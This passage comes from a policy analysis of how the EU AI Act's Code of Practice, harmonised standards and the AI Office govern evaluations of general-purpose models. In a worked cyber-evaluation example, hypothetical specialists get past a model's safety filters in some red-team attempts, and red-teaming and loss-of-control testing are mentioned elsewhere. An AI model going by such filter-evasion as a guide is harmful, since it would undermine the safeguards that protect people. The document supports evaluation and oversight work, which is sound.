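The Act lets providers do all their testing in-house, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires them to also have adequately qualified independent external evaluators assess the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exemptions applies. The qualifications include relevant expertise and information security. The evaluators must get adequate time, access and resources on the same terms as internal teams, subject to the chapter's rules on background checks. After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

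The first exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares the new model with a safe reference model one risk at a time, so a model could be exempt from outside tests for manipulation but still need them for cyber offence.

A reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with its report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The provider must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

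The new model then has to meet three conditions: the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from a negligible margin of error), and no known difference between the two models could materially increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

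This exemption is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is harder to justify when the reference model dates from before July 2025, because the exemption applies even if no outsider ever evaluated that model. Frontier developers will rarely qualify by comparison with a model that old, because their new models score much higher.

A more serious weakness is that small gains in capability can add up. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. If each version scores one point higher than the last and then serves as the reference for the next, the tenth successor would score ten points above the original without any new outside test. Appendix 2 does not clearly prevent this, although the provider must justify each comparison to the AI Office.

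The second exemption is for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter does not specify how much larger the safety margin should be, and the provider does not have to postpone the release. A four-week call followed by a four-week evaluation takes about eight weeks, so a provider that starts searching a month before launch has probably started too late.

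### How the external-testing rule changed

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester. It listed no exemptions, but the surrounding measure called for outside assessment only "as appropriate", especially for the more severe risks. The draft included questions for readers about when such assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, who would count as a suitable evaluator, and how the Code should take account of how immature the evaluation industry was.

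The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). Under it, providers would have told the AI Office in their reports whether and how outside assessments had informed the decision to release a model, and attached the assessors' reports. The draft also proposed performance indicators with numerical targets, such as comparing the risk with and without safeguards for 100 per cent of the systemic risks a provider identified.

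In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the rule much firmer. Providers would obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release unless the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The draft also dropped the performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. Some in industry wanted external assessment to remain optional. A few days after the draft appeared, the think tank interface (2025) described the question as still "fiercely contested".

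The final text of July 2025 kept outside testing as the default but narrowed what outsiders do. The third draft covered assessments of systemic risk, whereas Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations. An outside evaluator can therefore test whether a model can break into networks, but has no guaranteed part in judging whether the resulting risk is acceptable. The final text also replaced the third draft's phrase "sufficiently safe" with the detailed comparison with a reference model and the exemption for providers whose search for outside evaluators fails. These conditions are easier to check, and they also show a provider exactly what it must do to avoid outside testing.

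### What the AI Office receives

In a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the provider must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

The provider must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must explain how it ran and scored the tests, what tasks they contained and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where possible, with those of humans. For each relevant evaluation, it must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. It must also describe the access and resources that its internal and external evaluators had, though it can arrange for the external ones to tell the Office directly.

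The provider must also include in the Model Report any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. It must explain why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, show that an exemption applied.

These reporting rules are the part of the chapter that most resembles a protocol. Two providers may test the same risk in different ways, but the AI Office can at least see the differences. Providers publish only a summary for the public, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

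The AI Office must have the report by the time the provider places the model on the market, but the provider does not need approval. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that the Office gets an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape, but not the detailed evaluation results. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the Office sees those results.

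Providers must update the report when its justification no longer holds, and give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. Reasons for an update can include better evaluation methods and evidence that the old tests were a poor guide to real behaviour. Article 55 makes nobody responsible for replacing outdated tests. This rule partly fills that gap, but it still relies on the provider to notice when tests are outdated.

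For its most capable models, the provider also updates the report at least every six months. It may skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The provider keeps its evaluation records for at least 10 years after the model's release.

### A cyber evaluation from scenario to report

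Suppose a provider that has signed the Code wants to release a model more capable than its earlier ones. It cannot use the "similarly safe or safer" exemption. Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the provider has to assess it. The table shows the steps of that evaluation, up to the decision on whether to accept the risk. At each step, the Code requires a quality, and the provider has to decide what method or number satisfies it.

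| Step | Quality the Code requires | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | An appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail | One scenario, in which a criminal group of five breaks into hospital networks |
| Test method | State of the art, and appropriate for the model and the risk | Network-intrusion tasks on isolated machines, plus open-ended testing |
| Sample | Internal validity, for example through a large enough sample | 40 tasks |
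| Realism | External validity | Copies of old hospital systems, with no live defenders |
| Elicitation | State of the art, and at least equal to the criminals' own | Ten attempts per task, with common hacking tools |
| Safeguards | Tests of appropriate breadth and depth | Four specialists, who attack the filters for two weeks |
| Outside evaluation | Qualified evaluators with adequate time and access | One firm, for 20 business days |
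| Acceptance | Measurable tiers and an appropriate safety margin | A danger tier at 50 per cent of tasks, with a margin of 10 points |

With its safeguards switched off, the model solves 14 of the 40 tasks, or 35 per cent. The safety margin lowers the provider's threshold from 50 to 40 per cent, so the model appears to be below it. But 40 tasks are a small sample. If they are typical of the tasks an attacker would face, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 50 per cent. The Code requires the margin to allow for uncertainty, but it doesn't specify whether the provider should compare the threshold with the 35 per cent or with the top of the interval.

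The outside firm runs the same tasks with better scaffolding, and the model solves 17 of them, or 42.5 per cent, which is above the line. The Code has no rule for combining conflicting results, but the provider must take both into account and tell the AI Office whether and how the outside result informed its decision. The higher figure seems the better guide, since a skilled criminal group could presumably build similar scaffolding.

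The provider therefore treats the model as over the risk threshold without safeguards. In their two weeks, the four specialists got past the filters in 3 of 200 attempts, and the Code doesn't specify whether 1.5 per cent is low enough. Because the case for release now relies heavily on the filters, Appendix 3.3 calls for deeper testing than the provider had planned, but it doesn't specify how many more days are needed. The provider has the specialists continue for another two weeks, strengthens the filters, repeats the assessment and concludes that the risk is acceptable.

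The provider's Model Report contains both scores, the scoring rules, the number of attempts, the tests of the filters and the firm's report. The provider must also supply at least five random samples from its own 400 runs of the intrusion tasks. If a software fault had cut short one run in ten, the chance that five samples would include an affected run is only about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5), so the AI Office would be wise to ask for more samples.

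An official at the Office might think that 40 tasks were too few, or that the danger tier should have been set at 30 per cent. The report would give the official most of the facts needed to argue this. But the chapter sets no required number of tasks and no common tier, so the official would have to show that the sample was not "large enough" or the tier not "appropriate".

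## The case for harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC

A harmonised standard could specify how many tasks an evaluation needs. If it required at least 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, an official could check a provider's report against those numbers, and the provider would know them before it started testing. Supporters of European standards value this certainty. They also value that CEN and CENELEC reach agreement among companies, researchers, consumer groups and trade unions from many countries.

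### What supporters expect of a standard

The European Commission presents harmonised standards as a clear path to compliance for providers of high-risk systems, with less risk of legal challenges. This benefit comes from the presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and every assessor would have to review evidence that is hard to compare. Only a few providers have duties under Article 55, so the AI Office could probably read all their evidence, but it would still struggle to compare a model that solved 14 of one company's tasks with a model that solved 30 of another's.

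The second argument for harmonised standards is that they are written by consensus. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a set of slides that CEN and CENELEC prepared for national officials, states that organisations from more than 20 countries take part in JTC 21 and agree on the content together. They include large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs. A text that all of them can accept should overlook less than one written by a single company, and should meet less opposition once it applies.

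Supporters also want one method across the single market. In its current request to the standards bodies, the Commission argues that standards let companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, compete on equal terms, and that they indirectly lower costs, which benefits consumers. This argument is stronger for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models. Authorities in 27 member states could each interpret the rules for a CV-sorting program differently, whereas the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A standard for these models would mainly make providers' methods more alike.

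Bisconti and Galisai also suggest what a workable AI standard could contain. Because the same model can give different outputs to the same input, they would define reproducibility as stable measurements rather than identical outputs. Suppose a laboratory runs 40 tasks five times and the model solves 12, 14, 15, 13 and 16 of them. The average is 14 and the spread is small. A standard could require the provider to report both figures and to supply a test environment in which others can rerun the tasks. If a second laboratory then got 15, it would have confirmed the result, but a score of 22 would need an explanation.

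They would also separate general methods from thresholds, since an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. For Article 55, this could mean one standard on attempts, logs and statistics, and shorter ones for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other risks. Experts could then update the cyber tests without reopening the other standards.

### From request to citation

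Article 40 gives a cited standard its legal effect, and Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the general law on European standardisation, sets most of the procedure.

1. **Request.** The Commission consults the standards bodies, the AI Board and the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. A committee of member states gives an opinion. CEN and CENELEC may decline the request.
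2. **Drafting.** Working groups in JTC 21 write the text. Experts join through their national standards bodies. They use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and an annex links each relevant clause to the part of the Act it covers.
3. **Enquiry.** National standards bodies collect comments on the draft, including from people who are not their members, and vote on it. The working group then deals with the comments.
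4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it if the vote succeeds.
5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
6. **Citation.** The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

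European Commission officials also follow the drafting. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission wrote that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. The observers explain the law and point out problems early, but do not draft or vote.

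The Commission assesses standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard's text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. A standard for model evaluation would therefore have to settle many of the questions that the Code leaves to providers, such as how many attempts a model gets.

Under another item on the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The Code relies partly on qualified staff, adequate computing power and enough time to secure good evaluations, so drafters could not simply copy its Appendix 3 into a standard. But the Commission evidently does not apply this rule rigidly, since it has cited EN 18286, which is entirely about how a company organises itself.

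EN 18286 took almost 29 months to get from the Commission's first request to an agreed draft, and another 12 to take legal effect. The Commission made the request in May 2023, and the working group agreed on a draft on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took legal effect through the Official Journal on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records.

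### What the current requests cover

The Commission has made two requests for AI standards, known as M/593 and M/613. CEN and CENELEC call the second an amendment, although legally it replaced the first. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which is M/613, lists ten areas:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
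- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules.

All ten concern high-risk AI systems. They support Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, and none supports Article 55 or any other duty in the chapter on general-purpose models.

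Some of the standards cover different content from model evaluations, although their titles sound relevant. M/613 defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". An accuracy test for exam-scoring software would check whether it scores exams correctly. An evaluation under Article 55 tests for abilities that the developer may never have intended, such as breaking into a hospital's network. In M/613, the Commission also requests standards that reduce risks "in view of their intended purpose", but a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

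Public records up to October 2026 show no request for standards on general-purpose models and no JTC 21 project on them, though the records of projects are incomplete. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standardisation portal, counts 35 JTC 21 standards under development in July 2026 but names only 17. Those 17 cover topics including risk management, bias, computer vision and cybersecurity, but none is on general-purpose models.

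JTC 21 had little freedom to start such a project by itself. On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, including some that it acknowledged responded to market needs. The pause lasts until the committee has put the requested standards through public enquiry and dealt with the comments. Even without the pause, a standard that JTC 21 wrote on its own initiative would not be a harmonised standard, because those require a request from the Commission.

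The Commission would also have to decide in any future request how demanding the standard should be. M/613 defines the state of the art as what is "accepted as good practice in technology", which need not include research still at an experimental stage. The Code uses the same term for work that goes beyond best practice. If the Commission reused the M/613 definition for models, the standard could require less of providers than the Code does, while giving them stronger legal protection. Under Article 55(2), providers would also no longer be able to rely on the Code for whatever the standard covered. Supporters of standards therefore need a stricter definition in any request for models, to avoid lowering the level of testing.

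### The programme's record

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt the requested standards. According to their slides for the Council, the second request moved the deadline to August 2026. A published copy of the decision gives August 2025, presumably by mistake, since that would have left them ten weeks. By the end of July 2026 they had published one standard written to support the Act, EN 18286. It covers one of the ten areas, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite still to come.

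People involved have given several reasons for the delay. The Commission's Joint Research Centre observed in 2024 that the committee often found it hard to agree even on the scope of new projects. According to the slides, the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reported the following month. By then the risk-management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, and the cybersecurity group was rewriting its text after the Commission had found that it did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

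In October 2025 the technical boards adopted exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would make final comments before the enquiry. If national bodies supported a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The standards bodies defended the measures as temporary and necessary to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, and pointed out that the enquiry stayed open to everyone. Some experts in JTC 21 objected, and the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan to take account of their concerns.

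Skipping the formal vote saves a modest amount of time. For EN 18286, less than five of the 41 months from request to citation fell between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote. Skipping this stage would not have shortened the 29 months before there was an agreed draft. It also means that CEN and CENELEC may publish a standard without fixing a real fault that critics found during the enquiry.

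In the Omnibus, the European Union named the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

Defenders of the system can fairly answer that a model standard would take less time than this record suggests. The Commission made its first request before the Act was final, so the drafters were working towards a text that was still changing. EN 18286 took 27 months from the Act's publication in July 2024. At that pace, a request at the end of 2026 could lead to a citation in early 2029, about a year sooner than on the longer count. The committee also has experienced drafters now, and a request limited to model evaluation would not compete with nine other areas.

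But quality management was a relatively easy subject because drafters could draw on decades of standards from other industries. Drafters of an evaluation standard would have to choose methods in a young field, and they could not leave the choice open with words like "appropriate", which the Commission's checklist rules out as too vague. Two or three years also spans several generations of models. A committee could keep up only if it limited the standard to the parts that change slowly, or revised it much faster than it wrote the first version. Each revised version would need a new citation before it carried a presumption of conformity.

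### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It described the work as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

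In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also defended the companies' role, saying that the work needs their technical knowledge and that they are the main users of the resulting standards.

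The survey does not refute the complaint. It relies on a questionnaire, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which is why the complainants asked for their names. A head count is also a poor measure of influence. An expert whose employer pays for two days a week in the committee can draft far more text than a volunteer who attends once a month. The small drafting group of October 2025 probably increased this advantage, because it drew on experts who were already active.

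The Commission can't settle the dispute because it holds no official figures on how many experts come from industry. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

Public money offsets some of the imbalance. The EU gives average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation. These grants cover all their standardisation work, not only on AI. Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million and leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. ANEC worked on that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The European Economic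 and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, still called for stronger participation and better funding in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*.

Company influence would probably matter more in a standard for model evaluation than in one for high-risk systems. Thousands of firms with different interests could use a standard for high-risk systems, while perhaps 5 to 15 would use one for the most capable models. Those firms have the unreleased models, the computing power and much of the experience that drafters would need, and they would benefit from an easier test. The consensus rule gives other participants some protection, since a few companies cannot outvote everyone else, but it also lets determined participants delay a demanding text.

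### Public access and the courts

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards can have legal effects. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and relied on the Commission's duty to monitor their development and check the final drafts. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

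After the first judgment, the Commission increased its oversight of drafting and moved its citations of standards from the Official Journal's notices series to its legislation series. In its view, this control answers the complaint about private lawmaking. Independent experts decide the technical content, but it has no legal effect until a public authority has checked and cited it. Providers may also comply in another way.

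That is a reasonable defence of the result, but a weaker defence of the process. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical substance of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It could reject an evaluation standard that failed to cover adversarial testing, but it could not overrule the committee's choice of 40 tasks over 100 if both were defensible.

The standards bodies usually sell their texts. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, charges from €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286. This is a trivial cost for a frontier developer, but a researcher who wanted to examine ten drafts would pay about €1,500. The 2024 judgment lets the public request standards from the Commission instead, but the Commission maintains that this right starts only once a standard has been cited. It refuses access to drafts, minutes and agendas on the grounds that disclosure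 would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Critics can therefore read the text for free only after the important decisions have been made, unless their national body gives them access during the enquiry.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president on 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She welcomed the information on monitoring and inclusiveness but said that important issues of transparency remained. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to documents from the drafting process, and asked for a meeting before 16 June on whether the Commission could legally require more openness. Her inquiry was still open in May 2026.

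Anyone can buy a published harmonised standard or request a cited one, so these standards are unsuitable for test questions that must stay out of training data or for details of biological weapons. A harmonised standard could contain the rules for building, running and scoring such a test, but another body would have to hold the questions privately.

### What ISO and IEC could supply

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are already developing a series of standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. In November 2025, ETUC listed two parts as close to publication: an overview of AI system testing, and an analysis of verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose). Experts were writing Part 7, on red teaming, and Part 8, on the quality of generative systems that turn text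 prompts into text. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed the series as under development.

Part 7 is the closest to Article 55, which requires adversarial testing but does not describe it. A common procedure for red teams could help a provider show how it had planned and recorded its attacks. The provider could use it without waiting for a European standard, since the Code accepts technical evaluation standards as evidence of reproducibility. The provider would also have a better claim to a "standardised" protocol than if its own staff had written the protocol, though it would not gain a presumption of conformity.

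CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt international standards in full or refer to them. The Commission generally prefers this to writing new standards, and JTC 21 is developing some standards jointly with ISO and IEC, including one on logging. But M/613 allows a harmonised standard to build on international work only if that work is compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

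The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, to support the Act's quality-management duty, but rejected it because its concept of risk and overall objective were too different from the Act's. In November 2025, CEN and CENELEC nevertheless opened an enquiry on adopting it unchanged as a European standard. If they adopt it, a company that follows it would still need EN 18286 for the presumption of conformity.

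Part 7 could take the same course. ISO and IEC are preparing it as a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. CEN and CENELEC would therefore have to turn it into a European standard, at the Commission's request, before the Commission could cite it. Its instructions on planning and recording attacks could probably stay mostly the same. The European drafters would have to add the link to systemic risk, including which dangers a red team must look for and how hard it must try before reporting that it found none.

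## The case for the Commission and its AI Office

The Commission would have to request a European standard on red teaming before drafting began and cite it in the Official Journal once it was finished. It could instead avoid the years of drafting by specifying evaluation methods itself through the AI Office, which already supervises the providers that would have to use them.

Speed is the most obvious reason to have the Commission and its AI Office define the standards. Work on the GPAI Code began in October 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and the Commission published the Code about nine months later. The quality-management standard EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation. This comparison overstates the Code's speed advantage, since its drafters could write "appropriate" where a standard needs a testable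 requirement. But even if writing testable requirements had doubled the drafting time, the Code would have taken less than half as long as the standard.

The AI Office could also update its recommended tests more quickly. If new models solved all 40 tasks in a recommended hacking test, the Office could recommend a harder set within weeks. A harmonised standard would first need a formal revision and a new citation in the EU's Official Journal.

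The AI Office also has information that a standards committee lacks. Signatories of the Code send the Office their Model Reports, which include scores, the number of attempts per task and sample outputs. If five providers reported on cyber offence, and two had allowed one attempt per task while three had allowed ten, the Office would see that the scores were not comparable and could ask all five to allow ten. It can also formally demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office first did so on 24 August 2026.

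Finally, the Commission is accountable for its decisions in ways that a standards committee or a company's safety team is not. The European Parliament can force the Commission to resign, and a provider can challenge a fine in the EU courts.

### Formal powers and their conditions

The Commission's strongest formal powers over evaluation methods depend on conditions that nobody has met.

The power the Commission has used is the assessment of codes of practice under Article 56. This power lets it judge a text that other people wrote, but not change the wording. It cannot replace "large enough" samples with "at least 100 tasks", although it could warn the drafters of the next version that it would find a text without such a number inadequate. Its positive assessment of the current Code still has a large practical effect. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the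 Commission announced that for signatories it would focus enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the Code. So a signatory's main legal risk now depends on how the AI Office interprets phrases such as "large enough".

The Omnibus kept the assessment but ended the formal approval of codes, which the Commission might have used to extend the Code's influence to providers that had not signed.

Article 56, as adopted in 2024, also lets the Commission set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act, but only if there is no adequate code. The Commission could have used such rules to fix the number of tasks and attempts for every provider, including those that had not signed the Code. It lost this power when it accepted the Code. It could perhaps regain it by finding at a later review that the Code no longer covers the evaluation duty. That would be drastic, because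 signatories would lose their accepted way of showing compliance before the new rules were ready.

Under Article 41 of the Act, common specifications substitute for missing harmonised standards. In the 2024 wording, the Commission may adopt them for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems. Providers that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as under a harmonised standard, but those that do not must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. Common specifications therefore put more pressure on providers than harmonised standards do.

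The Commission may adopt common specifications only if it has first asked the European standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered something that does not fit the request or neglects fundamental rights. It must also have no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable time. The Commission has never requested a standard for general-purpose models, so it cannot yet adopt common specifications for evaluating them.

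Article 41 is faster than a standards committee mainly when the committee refuses the Commission's request. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 with a two-year deadline, and CEN and CENELEC accepted, it would normally have to wait until 2029 to see whether they delivered. If they refused, it could start drafting almost immediately.

Both kinds of implementing act must also go to a committee of member state representatives, which votes by qualified majority. The Commission cannot adopt a draft that the committee rejects. For common specifications, the Commission must also consult the Advisory Forum, a body of business and civil society representatives that first met only in June 2026.

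The Commission is freer to issue guidelines, which bind neither providers nor courts. Its July 2025 guidelines explain which models and companies the rules cover, but not how to test a model. In June 2026 the Commission published a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026), it planned guidelines on matters that this code does not cover. It could similarly issue guidelines on the points that Appendix 3 of the GPAI Code leaves open, without a vote by the member states.

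### What the AI Office tells signatories

Much of the AI Office's influence on evaluation methods comes from less formal work. The European Commission says the Code's signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the Code coherently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered two topics that affect evaluations.

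The AI Office explained how providers can analyse the use of a released model as part of their monitoring, and how the findings can complement their pre-release tests. This analysis could reveal that the tests were unrealistic. For instance, a provider might have tested its model with three hacking tools, then discover that many customers connect it to a fourth, which finds weak passwords much faster. The earlier score would no longer be a good guide, and the provider should repeat the test with the fourth tool, because the Code requires elicitation to match how customers are likely to use the model.

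The other topic was the marginal-risk clauses in some providers' safety frameworks. These clauses cover the case where a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model and the provider wants to go further with its own in response. Suppose a provider has set its danger threshold at 40 per cent of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 42.5 per cent. If a competitor already sells a model that solves 60 per cent, the provider could argue that its own release would add little risk. The AI Office insisted that providers rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

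The Office took a substantial position on a point that the Code leaves largely to providers, who set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Without amending the Code or changing how anyone runs a test, the Office limited the excuses for disregarding a bad result.

### Workshops, studies and an interpretive report

The AI Office gets much of its expertise on evaluations from outside. Its Network of Evaluators, which brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies, began with a workshop in December 2024 that over 70 organisations attended. The European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*, a Danish version of the invitation to a second workshop on 28 April 2025, describes how the Office wanted to develop criteria for good evaluations.

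Organisations were to submit evaluations they had already done. Independent reviewers would compare these with draft criteria for proportionate assessments of systemic risk, and the participants would then discuss the criteria. A summary would show where the evaluations met the criteria, where they fell short, and how the Office could improve the criteria. This is a sensible way to write a protocol because it reveals early on any criterion that no good evaluation can meet.

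The Network has no formal vote like that of the national standards bodies. Under the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), anyone who consented to join when attending either workshop is a member. The AI Office can consult members quickly, but it can't claim that they have approved a method.

Scientific studies have already influenced the Commission's guidance on other questions. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, coordinated experts from around the world who studied how to classify and assess general-purpose models. Their work informed the guidelines of July 2025, and the Commission published six of their reports that October. One is about safety benchmarks, while most of the others deal with whether a model falls under the rules, for example because of its training compute, capabilities or reach. Expert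 advice on how to test models could inform new guidelines in the same way.

The Commission has also begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets each measure from its wording, legal context and purpose, taking account of principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for providers. It also provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which requires providers to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks.

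The same approach would suit Appendix 3, although Commitment 8 has little to do with how to run a test. An interpretation of "large enough" could start from the evaluation's purpose, which is to find out whether a model is above or below a danger threshold. If the threshold is 50 per cent of tasks and the provider expects a score near 35, a sample of 40 tasks gives a 95 per cent confidence interval that just reaches the threshold. With 100 tasks, the interval would run from about 26 to 45 per cent, entirely below the threshold. A checklist could therefore require a sample large enough to distinguish the expected score from the threshold, instead of setting one sample size for all tests.

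### Evaluation tools for the regulator

The AI Office has some experience running evaluations itself. In July 2025, it and two other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the agent tests in a joint exercise on cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But it has turned to contractors for most of its own tools.

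The tender is worth €9.08 million, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the amounts for the five lots on specific risks, which leave about €1.08 million for the sixth.

| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
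| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing agents | about €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, describes similar work for each of the first five lots. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to model the risk, write scenarios and set thresholds. It then develops new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission and fits existing public evaluations into the same framework. It writes "a reference procedure and reporting template" for assessing risk with these evaluations. On request, it carries out more complex work such as red-teaming and uplift studies.

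A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the first lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists as partners SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Over three years they are to give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, and help shape "standardised reporting procedures". FAR.AI will also red-team as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio (2026) had earlier won a contract for similar evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so European and American officials may end up with related biological tests.

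The sociotechnical lot went to the consultancy Technopolis Group and partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists a risk-modelling approach and "a technical compliance toolkit" among the planned results. The project began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

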